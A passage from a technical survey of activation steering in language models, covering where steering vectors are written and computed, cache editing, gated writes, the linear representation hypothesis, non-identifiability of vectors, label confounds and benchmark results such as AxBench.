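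A version with one trained vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering, fell short of full fine-tuning by 2.6 points on Llama 3.2 1B, 4.7 on Gemma 3 1B, 3.4 on Qwen3 4B and 1.7 on Llama 3.1 8B. LoFiT, which trains vectors for selected attention heads, fell short by 7.3, 4.5, 2.3 and 9.2 points on the same models, in the same order. Writing to the residual stream worked much better than writing to selected heads in the two Llama models and slightly worse in the other two.

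This doesn't contradict the results for persona heads, because training can remove irrelevant content from a vector, whereas a difference in means keeps whatever separates the two sets of examples. But the paper notes that it did not separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering every layer. The form of the write also matters. ReFT, an older method, wrote to the residual stream at every layer with the same number of parameters, but it fell 6.5 points short in the smaller Llama, while the new method fell 0.2 points short.

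### How a write to the prompt lasts

At each layer, attention computes a key and a value from every token's residual stream. A token's key helps determine how much weight later tokens give it, and its value is the content they receive from it. The model stores both in the key-value cache and reuses them for each new token.

A vector written to a prompt token after layer 10 changes that token's keys and values from layer 11 onwards, and the changed entries stay in the cache throughout the answer. If a later token gives the steered token 5% of its attention in some head, 5% of the change in the value enters that head's output. The changed key can also raise or lower that percentage.

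Writing to generated tokens adds to this. Each new token receives the vector directly and also attends to earlier tokens that received it. The same coefficient can thus have very different effects at different positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which most answers began to break down:

| Tokens written to | Gemma | Llama |
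|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The number of steered tokens cannot by itself explain these limits, since writing to as many as 32 generated tokens was no more harmful than writing to one prompt token. Comparing positions requires a separate search for the steering strength at each one.

### One token or the whole answer

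Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared writing the vector at every generated token with stopping after one or five tokens, starting from the last token of the prompt. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Stopping early often kept much of the behavioural effect and did less damage to accuracy on other tasks, though steering throughout the answer sometimes had a stronger effect.

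A stronger write at one position can partly replace weaker writes at many. If a vector has strength λ at a set of positions S, the matching strength at position j alone is

β = λ × (total attention to the positions in S) / (attention to position j)

If an attention head attends equally to 128 positions, writing at strength 0.1 to all of them corresponds to writing at strength 12.8 to one. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu found that the strength this formula predicts matched the attention output of full steering more closely than the other strengths they tried. The formula covers a single attention head and assumes that the write hardly changes the attention weights. It can't determine which strength is best for behaviour, because an exact match to full steering could also reproduce the side effects of full steering.

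The effect of a brief write could last through the altered cache, through the words the model produced under steering, or both. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse. That opening alone could have sustained the refusal. But the write also influenced the format of answers that came after long reasoning, and the first word seems less likely to explain that. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the steered text, recompute the cache without the vector, and let the model continue.

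In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors and their strengths together for use on only a few prompt tokens. These vectors outperformed vectors for the full sequence on AxBench.

### Editing the cache directly

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model read the prompt normally and then changed the stored entries at one position, once, in every layer:

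K′ = K + aSᴷ and V′ = V + bSⱽ

Sᴷ and Sⱽ are the differences between the mean keys and values from prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps and those from prompts whose examples do not. Since the model has already processed the prompt, changing the stored keys and values at one layer cannot alter those at the next. Ordinary steering does alter them, and its effects can build up through the layers.

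This method beat ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons across four reasoning benchmarks and six models with up to 8 billion parameters, though often by only a point or two. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on the science test ARC-Challenge from 74.3% to 79.3% but lowered its score on the arithmetic test GSM8K from 68.5% to 67.2%.

By the time the cache holds the last prompt token, the model has already predicted the next token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, so that an edit to the cache can affect the first word of the answer.

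*Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the values, on the grounds that arithmetic on keys is destructive. Many models rotate each key, but not its value, by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a key difference recorded at position 50 points in a different direction from the one needed at position 200. The cache-steering results show that key edits don't always ruin the output, but editing values is safer when the difference is recorded at one position and applied at another.

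### A different strength for each token

Steering every token equally also changes tokens that need no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues scale the write by a gate between 0 and 1. For an additive vector, their formula becomes

h′ = h + g(h) λv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

At each layer, a classifier learns w and b from the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The write is stronger at tokens whose activations more closely resemble those of the toxic sentences.

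To limit damage to the model, every method in the comparison could raise perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Adding the gate to contrastive steering reduced toxicity from 13.7% to 8.6% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 14.2% to 9.8% in the 7-billion-parameter version. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell less, from 4.5% to 3.5%.

The gate locates toxic words only roughly. Given one toxic and one harmless token from the same post, it ranks the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time. If the classifier has learned nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5, and the method becomes ordinary steering at half strength.

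The steering strength can also depend on the token's projection onto the steering direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* sets a boundary m between wanted and unwanted projections. A token whose projection ρ is below m moves by 2α(m − ρ), and other tokens are unchanged. With m = 2 and α = 0.5, a token at −1 moves by 3 and a token at 1.8 moves by 0.2, so both end at 2.

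Prompts affect some tokens more than others, so *Steer Like the LLM* learns a coefficient for each token from its activations. It trains these coefficients so that the steered activations match those a prompt produces as closely as possible.

### Where to compute the vector

The best place to compute a vector from may differ from the best place to write it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* always wrote to generated tokens but computed the vectors from six combinations of text and position. It tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. The figures are average success rates at the best layers and strength, so they are more useful for comparison than for estimating performance.

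| Text the model processed | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best text to compute the vector from contains no answer that shows the behaviour. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it, whereas by the end of a finished answer it no longer needs to. Averaging over an answer that follows an instruction still works fairly well, probably because the model is still continuing the behaviour at many of the answer's tokens. This may explain why *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, which also used answers that followed instructions, got better vectors from averaged answers than from the last prompt token.

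A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers took the direction that dominated the recordings made just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama.

States recorded just before the behaviour also contain the question and the start of the answer, which have nothing to do with the concept. The paper removes them by tail subtraction:

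v = average of [h(instruction, examples, question, start of answer) − h(question, start of answer)]

Both states come from the last token. Compared with subtracting ordinary contrast examples, this approach raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60.1% to 86.3% in Gemma, from 58.4% to 72.5% in Qwen and from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama.

The last token of a prompt is usually part of the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens varies between models, which can change the best position to record from. Code that counts back a fixed number of tokens may therefore record activations from a different part of the prompt in each model.

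### Moving a vector to another site

Vectors taken from one token position can be useful at another, since the strongest ones in the table came from the last prompt token and worked on generated tokens. Multiplying a head's vector by that head's part of the output matrix is enough to move it to the residual stream. Moving a vector from the residual stream to a head loses everything outside the head's 128 dimensions.

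Moving a vector between layers is less predictable. *Where Steering Signals Come From* searched over source and write layers separately, and McKenzie and colleagues got better text by writing layer-50 directions at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B. These cases show that a vector can work at a layer other than its source, but not how far it can move in general. Trying every pair of source and write layers among 18 layers would take 324 combinations at each strength, compared with 18 if the two layers always match. A search needs fewer runs if it first finds a good write layer using vectors computed at the layer they are written to, then tries vectors from a few other layers there, rescaled to the same length.

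## Why successful steering does not show what a direction means

Suppose adding a vector makes a model more polite on every prompt a researcher tries. This shows that the vector produces polite text, but it does not test whether the model represents politeness along that direction when nobody is steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a working vector a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents the concept is a stronger claim, because it requires the vector to match an internal variable through which the model computes its output.

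### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers take the step from the first claim to the second because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three meanings of it:

- **Subspace:** word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, all differ along one direction.
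- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the model's state.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The case for the hypothesis is strongest at the last layer, where the three meanings fit together. If h is the final normalised state and u gives a token's unembedding direction, then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

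Suppose u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man), and the differences for all similar pairs point along one direction g. Then h · g measures gender for every pair. Adding a vector s that has a positive dot product with g makes the female word of each pair more likely relative to the male one. If s is also at right angles to u(King) − u(king), adding s does not affect capitalisation.

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and translations. For 26 of them, the differences between matched words were much better aligned than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. In the steering test, without a write, the model continued the prompt "Long live the"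 with "king". As the strength of the write increased, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five, while the odds of "King" relative to "king" stayed about the same.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such directions, arguing that next-token training and gradient descent together push models towards representing concepts linearly.

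The proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the state that the unembedding matrix multiplies, with no nonlinear step in between. Steering usually happens many layers earlier, in the middle of the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure there, and that nobody has explained why.

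Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, and whether it concerns reading the feature or the model's use of it. How the feature is defined can change the result. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

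### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction used to detect a concept can differ from the one used to steer toward it. Park and colleagues compute a steering vector by multiplying the detection direction g by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which generally changes its direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which directions that detect a concept suppress it when added.

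Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why the cosine between a steering vector and a probe can mislead. A steering vector (1, 1) and a probe with weights (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. If the second coordinate of every activation is multiplied by 10, the steering vector becomes (1, 10), and the probe's weights must become (1, 0.1) to give the same readings. The cosine falls to 0.20, although the activations carry the same information. Inside an attention head, the weights can be adjusted to stretch the queries and keys in this way without changing any output, so cosines measured there depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

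Yao and colleagues give the "refusal direction" as an example of a claim that combines two different objects. The researchers who found it added the difference in means to the activations, where its length matters, and also projected its direction out of them, where length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but the conclusion that refusal depends on one direction is stronger than either experiment supports alone.

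### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering cannot single out one direction even in principle. For small writes, the logits change by αJv, where J is the downstream Jacobian including the readout. Suppose some vector v₀ is silent, meaning that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

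and v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as v does. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and observing the output can't show which of them stands for the concept.

In the toy model with a four-number stream, v₀ = (2, −3, 1, −0.4) is silent for the prompt state (1, 1, 3, 5). Adding it to the steering vector (2, 0, −2, 0) gives (4, −3, −1, −0.4), which is nearly twice as long and has a cosine of only 0.69 with the original. At α = 0.1, both vectors raise the probability of "wonderful" to 22%. At α = 1, the original raises it to 99% and the altered vector to 97%. The results differ at α = 1 because writing at full strength switches on the later unit, which does respond to v₀.

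The toy model must have silent components, which don't affect its output, because its stream has more coordinates than its vocabulary has words. A real model's vocabulary is much larger than its stream is wide, so comparing the two sizes doesn't guarantee silent components. However, the final normalisation removes changes along the final state's own direction, so on any one prompt, at least one component of a vector written at an earlier layer has no first-order effect on the next token.

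However, the component that has no first-order effect on the output generally differs from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are exactly equivalent to first order on all prompts only if they differ by a component that has no such effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this condition and expect models to meet it, because they think the output is sensitive to the same few directions on different prompts. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B is sensitive to 57 directions out of 4,096. If each prompt had an unrelated set of 57, then with 72 prompts every component would affect the output on at least one of them. The truth is probably between these extremes, but Ostrow and colleagues found that an average Jacobian may resemble none of the individual ones, which is evidence against a single shared set.

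The estimate of 57 is inconclusive because it comes from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can produce variation along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would show no variance regardless of how the model used them. Later layers may also respond to a direction along which activations rarely vary. Oskin's random "private" directions had a strong effect once there was a unit to read them.

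### What the equivalence tests measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They computed each vector v from 50 contrastive pairs at the middle layer and scored the steered text with existing classifiers. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If d was below 0.2, they treated the scores as equivalent.

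With ten random additions per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Vectors extracted by principal component analysis instead had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 with the originals, but the largest d was 0.25. Several problems with these results make their support for the argument weaker than it looks.

The random vectors added to v in the main test had length 1, while v kept its natural length. If v were 5 units long, such an addition would turn it by only 11 degrees and lengthen it by 2%. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by about 0.11 on average. The test may therefore show only that a very small change to the vector makes no detectable difference.

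A separate test used additions of the same length as v and compared the next-token logits. The addition moved the logits by 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama. A silent component would have moved them by 0%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a ratio R, which divides the effect of the addition by the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector of the same length. R was below 1 for every trait, as one should expect even if the addition is just as disruptive as a random vector. If v and the random vector each move the logits by a distance L in unrelated directions, the resulting logits are √2 L apart, while the addition moves the logits by L. R is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Qwen, the five values were 0.71, 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.67. Llama's values, from 0.47 to 0.68, are more compatible with a partly silent component.

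The paper also does not report how the classifier results for each vector compare with no steering. Two vectors that barely affect the classifier's output will look equivalent, so a small d between them means little unless each has a large d against no steering. Weak effects are the easiest explanation for the case the paper calls most striking, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. The second vector is a principal component, which has no natural sign, so it could just as well have pointed the opposite way. If its effect were large and roughly linear, reversing the vector would reverse the effect, and the two vectors' results would no longer match.

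Some results are also above the threshold. Over 50 random additions, the average d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test on different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. The paper attributes this to noisier classifiers, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should lower d for a given difference.

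The conclusion has stronger support than the experiments, because most steering studies report an average score for one behaviour instead of comparing all the logits on every prompt. As with a single logit, the first-order change in this score depends on only one direction, the gradient of the score averaged over the prompts. Any component at right angles to that gradient leaves the average unchanged, even if it raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, that leaves 4,095 dimensions free. An average score therefore cannot identify a direction, whether or not the Jacobians share a silent component. Results for individual prompts and unrelated behaviours would rule out many of the vectors that produce the same average.

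### When the vector captures the answer label

A steering vector can also have a large, specific effect that comes from a concept other than the intended one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows this with a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic.

In one experiment, models were given a premise and a second statement and had to say whether the second followed from the first ("entailment") or contradicted it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly every entailment right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

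The steering vector was the difference in means between successes and failures. For contradiction questions, every success contains the answer "contradiction" and every failure the answer "entailment", so the vector could reflect better reasoning or just a preference for one word. The same confound arises in any two-way task where the failures fall in one class.

Yuan and Vlachos repaired the model's accuracy on contradictions, raising it to 100%, by writing the vector at layer 13 of 16. Other questions were unaffected only because the vector was switched off for them. In a transfer test, they applied the vector to related questions that use the same two labels and that the model already answers well. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298.

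The model wrote out its reasoning before the label, but steering only the reasoning repaired nothing, while steering only the label token gave the full repair. In three other reasoning tasks, adding a constant to the label's logit had the same effect on accuracy as the vector. The matching accuracy is limited evidence, because any intervention that makes a model give one answer to everything will get the same accuracy. On one of the tasks, Llama scored 50% both before and after steering, although it had switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction".

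A shuffled control can also fail here. Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned the success and failure labels, and the resulting vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". With a true shuffle, the label direction should cancel on average, but any one shuffle leaves a small remainder. This remainder tends to lie along the direction in which the activations vary most, which is probably the label direction, and scaling the vector to a fixed length restores it to full strength. Because its sign is random, researchers should use more than one shuffle and also compare the shuffled vectors before scaling.

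Yuan and Vlachos propose three ways to remove the label from the vector but give no results for any of them:

- **Balance the sets**, so that both answers are equally common among successes and failures. This needs a model that gets some questions of each kind right and some wrong, which theirs did not.
- **Project out the labels' unembedding directions.** This removes the vector's direct effect on the label scores. A later layer could still turn what remains into the same preference.
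- **Swap the labels' meanings** in half of the examples, so that the correct answer no longer goes with one word.

None of the less ambitious changes tested in the paper clearly solved the problem. A vector from principal component analysis still lowered accuracy on entailments to 44.2%. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9% and caused 3,465 new errors. The results for weaker writes are contradictory. According to the paper's text, strengths of 0.5 or less were too weak to correct the answers to the target questions, but its table shows 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. A weaker write might therefore do less damage than the write at strength 1.5.

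A "correctness" vector built from correct minus wrong answers may also capture which answer the model already gives more probability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, note that in a competent model this is usually the correct answer. To separate the two explanations, they chose questions on which the model gave a wrong answer more probability. In Gemma 3 4B, on tests of social bias and safety, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers steered the model towards whichever answer started out more probable, even when it was wrong. The steering result comes from one small model, but probes in other models support the same explanation. Probes trained only to pick the more probable of two wrong answers could still select correct answers on new questions.

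A measure of steering success can also mislead if it is based on the vector itself. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, the researchers ran each steered text through the unsteered model and projected its activations onto the concept vector. In one test, steering raised the projection by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge comparing the texts found no difference in 95% to 98% of cases.

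### Function vectors and concept vectors

If a direction represents a concept in general, it should stay much the same when the language or format of the question changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the vectors that steer best have this property. They presented seven relations between words, such as antonym, translation and past tense, in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

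Function vectors and concept vectors both add up the outputs of selected attention heads, but the heads are chosen differently. For function vectors, the researchers broke the pattern in a prompt's examples, replaced a head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer. They kept the heads with the largest effect. For concept vectors, they compared each head's outputs across all pairs of prompts and kept the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format.

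The two methods chose different heads from similar layers. In every model, their top five heads did not overlap, and their top 20 shared at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors were much more stable across formats, but the researchers had chosen the concept-vector heads for that stability, so the steering experiment is the better test.

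Each steering prompt mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with a new word. Without steering, the models tended to continue with French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with antonym vectors, in percentage points.

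| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French function vector produced the beginnings of French antonyms, and the multiple-choice one produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These vectors carry both the relation and the format of the questions they came from. They usually steered better than concept vectors when the prompt being steered had the same format. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the format differed, though some function vectors also still worked for particular relations and models.

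Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that the function heads then carry out, or may belong to a separate backup mechanism, but their results do not show which. If the concept heads are only a backup, the model does not normally use the concept vector to produce its answer, even though that vector is the more stable one.

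### A reliable control without a unique meaning

One reply is that steering does not need a unique direction. If a hundred different vectors make a model equally polite without harming anything else, any of them will do. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this and call the limitation "representational, not functional". A vector can also be meaningful without being unique. A model may store a concept in several directions, and a vector that overlaps with them can carry information about the concept even if part of the vector is irrelevant.

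People who only want control can leave open what a vector represents, as long as they use it under conditions in which someone has tested it. Two vectors that have the same effect on one set of prompts may have different effects on another, because a component that had no effect on the first set may affect the output on the second. Yuan and Vlachos's vector gave perfect control on contradiction questions but was harmful on entailment questions. Users therefore have to test a vector on the kinds of prompts, formats and languages in which they will use it.

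Other uses of steering vectors depend on the stronger claim. Someone who monitors a model for dishonesty by projecting its activations onto a steering vector assumes that a direction that changes the model's honesty when added also indicates how honest the model is without steering. Someone who removes the direction and concludes that the model can no longer represent the concept assumes that no other direction represents it. Neither assumption follows from successful steering, however large or reliable the effect.

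## Experiments with labelled concepts so far

A concept is labelled when researchers know, without consulting the model, which examples contain it. Labels let them test separately how well a direction detects a concept and how well adding it induces that concept. In a third test, called naming, they add the direction and ask the model to identify what was added.

### Reading and writing the same 500 concepts

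*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested reading and writing separately on the same 500 concepts, drawn from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse-autoencoder features with automatically generated descriptions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept. For contrast, the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. The experiments used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

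In the detection task, each method scored about 72 new passages per concept. To make the task harder, some passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answered ten general instructions per concept. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. The scores in the table are averages over the four layers.

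| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the catalogue's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
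| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was clearly best at steering. Difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but difference in means steered more than twice as well. Depth also affected detection and steering differently. In the 9B model, moving difference in means from layer 20 to layer 31 lowered its detection score only from 0.955 to 0.921 but halved its steering score from 0.322 to 0.158.

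The word-count classifier doesn't use Gemma's activations, yet its detection score is within 0.03 of the best method's. Vocabulary alone is nearly enough for the task, so a high score proves little here. The difference in means may also include a difference in writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it. The hard passages make it more difficult to score well on style alone, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

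The labels are also less fair to autoencoders than to the other methods. Difference in means uses texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, whereas an autoencoder feature is found first and its label is a guess at what it represents. A feature may therefore get a low steering score only because its label is wrong. Wu and colleagues partly blame the catalogue, which is skewed towards single words rather than abstract ideas. But when they used the labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 and steering did not improve.

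### Better labels for autoencoder features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took their labels from people instead. Users of the Stack Exchange forums tag their own posts, for example with "baseball", and the researchers looked for autoencoder features that matched these tags in 11 forums. They counted a feature as predicting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. Each pair of feature and tag then received the score

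calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts tagged posts that the feature picked out, FP counts untagged posts that it picked out, and FN counts tagged posts that it missed. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their setting makes w about 10, so activity on an untagged post costs ten times as much as missing a tagged one. They ignored tags with too few posts and features with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

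These experiments steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by holding a feature's activation at a fixed value on every token. With the "alcohol" feature, the model correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. For several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's LoRA result, roughly 0.6 for this model. That is far above AxBench's published score for difference in means, but below the score for prompting.

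The labels and the choice of features seem to explain most of the improvement over AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their catalogue labels, the scores stayed close to AxBench's, so the new steering procedure probably didn't cause the improvement. Features their method selected did better than random ones even with the catalogue labels, which suggests that selection alone helps. Using sparser autoencoders made little difference.

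Simpler labels also make the task easier for every method. Prompting, for example, scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the catalogue's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute difference-in-means vectors for the new tags, so their result shows that well-chosen autoencoder features can steer, but not whether those features would beat difference-in-means vectors for the same concepts.

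Unexpectedly, filtering features by their influence on the output added only a little. Features chosen only by when they are active could also steer the output toward the matching topic. This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection did not help steering, but the two studies selected features differently. AxBench started from a concept and took the best feature available, however poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs and kept only the closest matches.

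So far, the approach has not transferred well to Llama 3.1 8B, which the available autoencoders could not steer effectively. The judge also made mistakes that lower the scores. For example, a feature labelled "cavalry" made the model replace a chicken with a horse, but the judge gave it zero for the concept.

### Vectors for exact mathematical concepts

Unlike user tags, mathematical concepts have exact definitions, which determine, for example, which objects are groups. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* relied on this precision to test difference-in-means vectors in two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Each concept's vector was the average activation at the last token of its texts minus the average over all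 concepts.

The study added vectors for 53 concepts while the models answered unrelated questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week. It added them at every position, at layer 16 of 28 in the smaller model and layer 36 of 64 in the larger one. At a strength of 0.3 times the stream's typical length, the answers' projection onto the concept's vector moved in the intended direction for 48 of the 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one, compared with about 26 expected by chance.

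The text hardly changed, however. In the smaller model, the concept's name appeared at most once per 10,000 words, with or without steering. The judge found no difference between most steered and unsteered answers, although it could detect a single added sentence. When the study inserted one real sentence about the concept into an unsteered answer, without naming the concept, the projection rose by 0.15 standard deviations and the judge preferred the edited text by 33 percentage points (wins minus losses). Steering moved the projection further than this sentence did.

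The vectors had a larger effect where the concept was already relevant. The study took texts about a concept, such as "field", and added the vector for a more general one, such as "ring". In the smaller model, this raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. Even there, the effect was not specific to the steered concept, whose projection ranked only 17th to 48th among 136 concepts by how much it moved. Inserting real sentences did no better on this ranking, so the projection itself is an imprecise measure.

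The writing is probably weak because these vectors barely overlap with the direction that produces the concept's name. The study computed that direction for each name with the Jacobian lens and did the same for 48 emotions. It then ranked all tokens by how much each vector raised their probability.

| Concepts | Average cosine with the writing direction | Rank of the name, smaller model | Rank of the name, larger model |
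|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.06 to 0.09 | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematics, everyday words such as "ring" | 0.02 to 0.03 | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematics | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

The ranks are medians at two strengths. The writing direction put the name at a median rank of 1 in every group. A vector with a cosine of 0.01 to the writing direction moves the residual stream along that direction by a hundredth of the vector's length. It would need to be about 100 times as strong to affect the name as much as the writing direction does, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths.

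The standard method for computing these vectors also misses information that the model has available. Texts about S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers, even though the integers under addition form an abelian group and S₃ does not. A linear probe trained on statements about other structures could tell true statements from false ones of this kind, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one.

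The study also computed vectors from questions about whether various objects belong to a structure. It recorded the activations at the object's name and subtracted the average for non-members from the average for members. These vectors separated new members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, against 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vectors on the same questions. Both methods subtract one average from another, so the ordinary vectors' failure comes from their texts, token position and baseline.

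### Colours and shapes in images

Images allow labels that leave little to interpretation, because the program that draws a red square fixes both its colour and its shape. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, used such images to compute vectors for six colours. They averaged the image tokens for each colour and subtracted the overall average. They then steered three vision-language models by swapping one colour for another in the image tokens, before these enter the language model:

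h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

Here a and b are unit vectors for the original and new colours. The swap needs no separately chosen strength, because it adds the same amount of b as it removes of a.

On 60 photographs of real objects, the models reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases, although every vector came from simple drawings. Vectors from linear probes worked in 3.7% of cases in two of the models and 61% in the third. As on AxBench, a direction that separates the classes can be nearly useless for steering.

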